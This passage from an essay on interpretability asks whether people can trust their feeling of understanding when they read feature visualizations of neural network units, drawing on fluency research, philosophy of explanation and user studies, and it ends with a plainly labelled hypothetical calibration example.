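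No group took the test without having seen the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions. People could have made some of the correct predictions using common sense about loans. The final ratings may also be too low, because a bad score is discouraging. Chromik and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to images, where people have a lifetime of practice.

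### When a picture is easy to take in

That practice could itself create false confidence. People judge their own knowledge by processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty that comes with any mental work. According to Gaviria and Corredor, people typically expect to remember less of what they find hard to process, and they typically do remember less of it, so the feeling is often right.

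Ease can also make a statement seem true. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino gave students 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how likely each was to be true. Twenty statements appeared every time. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new statements hardly changed. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Many other experiments have replicated the effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis covered 51 studies of it.

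The effect was small, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and the students knew little about most of the statements. In later experiments, the effect largely disappeared when every statement in a list was a repeat, presumably because none then felt easier than the rest. Christian Unkelbach showed in 2007 that the effect can reverse if people first learn that the easy statements tend to be false.

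An apparent effect of ease may also come from people's beliefs about ease. Gaviria and Corredor describe an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that a word's colour affects how easily they process it. Colour then influenced how well people expected to remember the words, but not how well they remembered them.

A natural-looking picture could raise people's ratings of how well they understand a unit in either of two ways. People recognise a dog in a photograph almost instantly because they have seen so many dogs and photographs, and they could mistake that ease for ease in understanding the unit. Or they may simply believe that a realistic picture is a better explanation.

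Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people know when they have understood a visualization. The closest evidence comes from Borowski and colleagues, who recorded how confident people were and how long they took to answer. On correct answers, people who had studied photographs were very confident much more often than people who had studied synthetic images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. We would expect both differences if photographs were simply easier to take in, but people were also right more often with photographs, so the extra confidence may have been justified. A direct test would need pictures that help people predict a unit's response equally well but differ in how easy they are to take in.

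Studies of other kinds of pictures have had mixed results. Eryn Newman and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more likely to believe a trivia claim when a related photograph appeared beside it, even when the photograph gave no evidence for it. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis* describes an experiment in which McCabe and Castel asked 156 students to judge whether articles made sense scientifically. The articles came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture. The brain images raised the ratings, but ten later experiments by another team, with nearly 2,000 people, found little or no effect. These results don't justify assuming that every attractive picture makes people overconfident.

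### Trout and Grimm on the feeling of understanding

Philosophers disagree about how far to trust the feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it is highly unreliable because people are generally overconfident and the feeling often reflects this. According to Ylikoski, Trout would abandon the notion of understanding altogether. Ylikoski objects that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that the idea that people are generally overconfident has been criticized. Keil's experiments avoid both objections because they measure overconfidence about explanations specifically. They support the weaker conclusion that people should check the feeling before relying on it.

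Stephen Grimm argued in 2009 that the feeling of understanding is fallible but can be a good guide for people whose background beliefs about a subject are largely correct. When a mechanic hears that a worn belt caused a squeal and feels that the explanation fits, that feeling is some evidence that it does, because it draws on years of accurate knowledge about engines. An astrologer can have the same feeling about an explanation that refers to Saturn, but the beliefs behind it are false.

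So one crux is how often people's background knowledge is good enough. The psychological evidence only partly supports Grimm. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Having once known a subject well can make people feel that they still know it well.

Networks are a hard case even if Grimm is right. Viewers have excellent background knowledge about dogs and photographs, but they have to judge what a unit responds to, and networks sometimes use patterns that no viewer knows about. In the hypothetical hospital, a radiologist's knowledge of lungs would make an image of healthy-looking tissue feel like a sensible explanation, even though the classifier relied on the scanner's ripple. Knowledge of networks may not help much either. Borowski and colleagues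 found no significant difference in accuracy between people who knew this kind of network and people who didn't, though their study had only 23 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

Whether people can trust their feeling of understanding also depends on feedback. The mechanic's feeling is trustworthy partly because misdiagnosed cars come back. If such feedback can train the feeling, Trout's pessimism applies mainly to fields where people rarely find out that they were wrong. Chromik and colleagues' results show that feedback can lower an inflated rating, but not that it helps people judge the next explanation better. Ylikoski thought in 2009 that nobody knew whether people could learn to judge their own understanding better, and was doubtful because research on reading had found that people don't easily learn to judge their own comprehension.

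### Impressions of visualizations

Borowski and colleagues also showed each participant the synthetic images for a channel together with photographs that strongly activate it, and asked how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. They used three channels, all picked for looking interpretable. The average rating was close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely.

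People who studied such images predicted the channels' responses well above chance in both experiments, although these ratings alone would imply that the images are of little use. The comparison is loose, because the ratings and the predictions concerned different channels, but it suggests that people can underrate an explanation as well as overrate it.

Participants in the second experiment gave the ratings again at the end, after making a long series of predictions and seeing the correct answer each time. They rated the synthetic images for one of the three channels as slightly more intuitive than before, and their ratings for the other two didn't change significantly. Feedback on predictions evidently did little to change how intuitive the images seemed.

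In conversations afterwards, some participants called the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first "gut feeling" about them was more reliable than further thought. Three stressed that they had relied heavily on the images that barely activate the channel, as one would expect if they were partly working by elimination. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

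Colin and colleagues recorded confidence to help distinguish ambiguous features from misread ones. If people describe a feature in different ways and aren't confident, the feature is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions fit the evidence badly, they have misread it. Confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with how well a description fitted and 0.30 with how far people agreed, so it was a weak guide to individual features. It was a very poor guide for DINOv2, whose features drew the highest confidence.

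### What people add to an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that people often don't notice when they infer more than an explanation supports. They interviewed nine people about a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person studied three kinds of explanation and tried to extract information, some of which the explanations didn't contain.

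The participants mostly read the available information correctly. When information they needed was missing, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and based their answer on it. For example, one kind of explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score changes as one fact about them varies. Some participants took the curve's shape as evidence of how important that fact was to the original score, which the curve doesn't measure.

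Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they leave out technical details for simplicity, but people need those details to know what they can infer. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct their misunderstandings. Someone who has already drawn a conclusion from one explanation may have no reason to check whether the next one conflicts with it.

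The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people why the explanation they have can't answer their question before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

Viewers can also read too much into pictures of units, although this study didn't include any. A feature visualization doesn't show which prior shaped it, how strongly the unit responds to ordinary photographs, or whether the unit affects the network's answer. Viewers can easily fill these gaps with assumptions. If they see fur in the picture, they may assume that the unit detects fur, and then that the network uses the fur to recognise dogs. A caption giving the name of the prior and the unit's typical activation would be a simple precaution, but the chatbot results suggest that it should also state what the picture can't show.

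### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers can measure how far people's feeling of understanding misleads them by recording it before a prediction test. Participants study the pictures that explain a unit of the network and then, before they see any test photographs, estimate what percentage of their predictions will be right. A percentage is more useful than a label such as "very confident" because researchers can compare it directly with the percentage the participant gets right.

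Suppose 100 people study plain pictures and another 100 study natural-looking pictures of the same units. Everyone chooses between estimates of 60, 80 and 95 per cent, then makes 20 predictions by picking one of two photographs. The results might be:

| Estimate | People, plain pictures | Accuracy | People, natural-looking pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 62% | 20 | 60% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 30 | 74% |
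| 95% | 15 | 93% | 50 | 78% |

Both groups are right 73 per cent of the time overall, so by an ordinary prediction test the two kinds of picture are equally good. To compare the groups' confidence, let $n_k$ be the number of people who gave estimate $c_k$, let $a_k$ be their accuracy, and let $n$ be the total number of people. Average overconfidence is

$$O = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(c_k - a_k)$$

This is about −1 percentage point for the plain pictures and about 10 for the natural-looking ones. In this invented case, naturalness made people more confident but no better at predicting the unit.

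The average gap between people's estimated and actual accuracy can be zero even when their estimates are wrong, for example if they are 15 points too confident about half of the units and 15 points too cautious about the rest. Someone who estimated 73 per cent for every unit would also have been right on average, but their estimates wouldn't have shown which units they understood. In the example, people shown natural-looking pictures are overconfident, but their accuracy still rises from 60 to 78 per cent as their estimates rise, so the estimates are informative once a researcher corrects for the overconfidence.

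People can look overconfident without having an illusion of understanding. If their estimates of their own accuracy vary randomly, some of those who say 95 per cent will have guessed too high, and the group's average accuracy will be below 95 per cent. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this kind of effect, called regression to the mean, explains part of a related finding that unskilled people overrate their skills. A difficult test can also make everyone look overconfident. Comparing groups who see different kinds of picture but take the same test helps with both problems, because each problem should affect the groups about equally.

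The test photographs should be hard to sort by elimination. Otherwise, people who don't understand a unit could still sort them correctly, and their confidence would seem well justified. Each person should also make several predictions, because with only one each, the accuracy of the 15 people in the smallest group would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

Researchers could test whether feedback makes the feeling of understanding more reliable by showing half of the participants the answers after every unit and checking whether their estimates for later units become more accurate. Either result would bear on the dispute between Trout and Grimm and on how to train people who inspect networks.

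Interpretability researchers can run the same check on themselves. Ylikoski argues that scientists are in a worse position than Keil's participants, because they have no expert explanation to compare with their own. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, which means committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. This takes little effort for a single unit. A researcher can write down what the unit seems to respond to, predict its response to 50 new photographs, rate their confidence in each prediction, and then run the photographs through the network.
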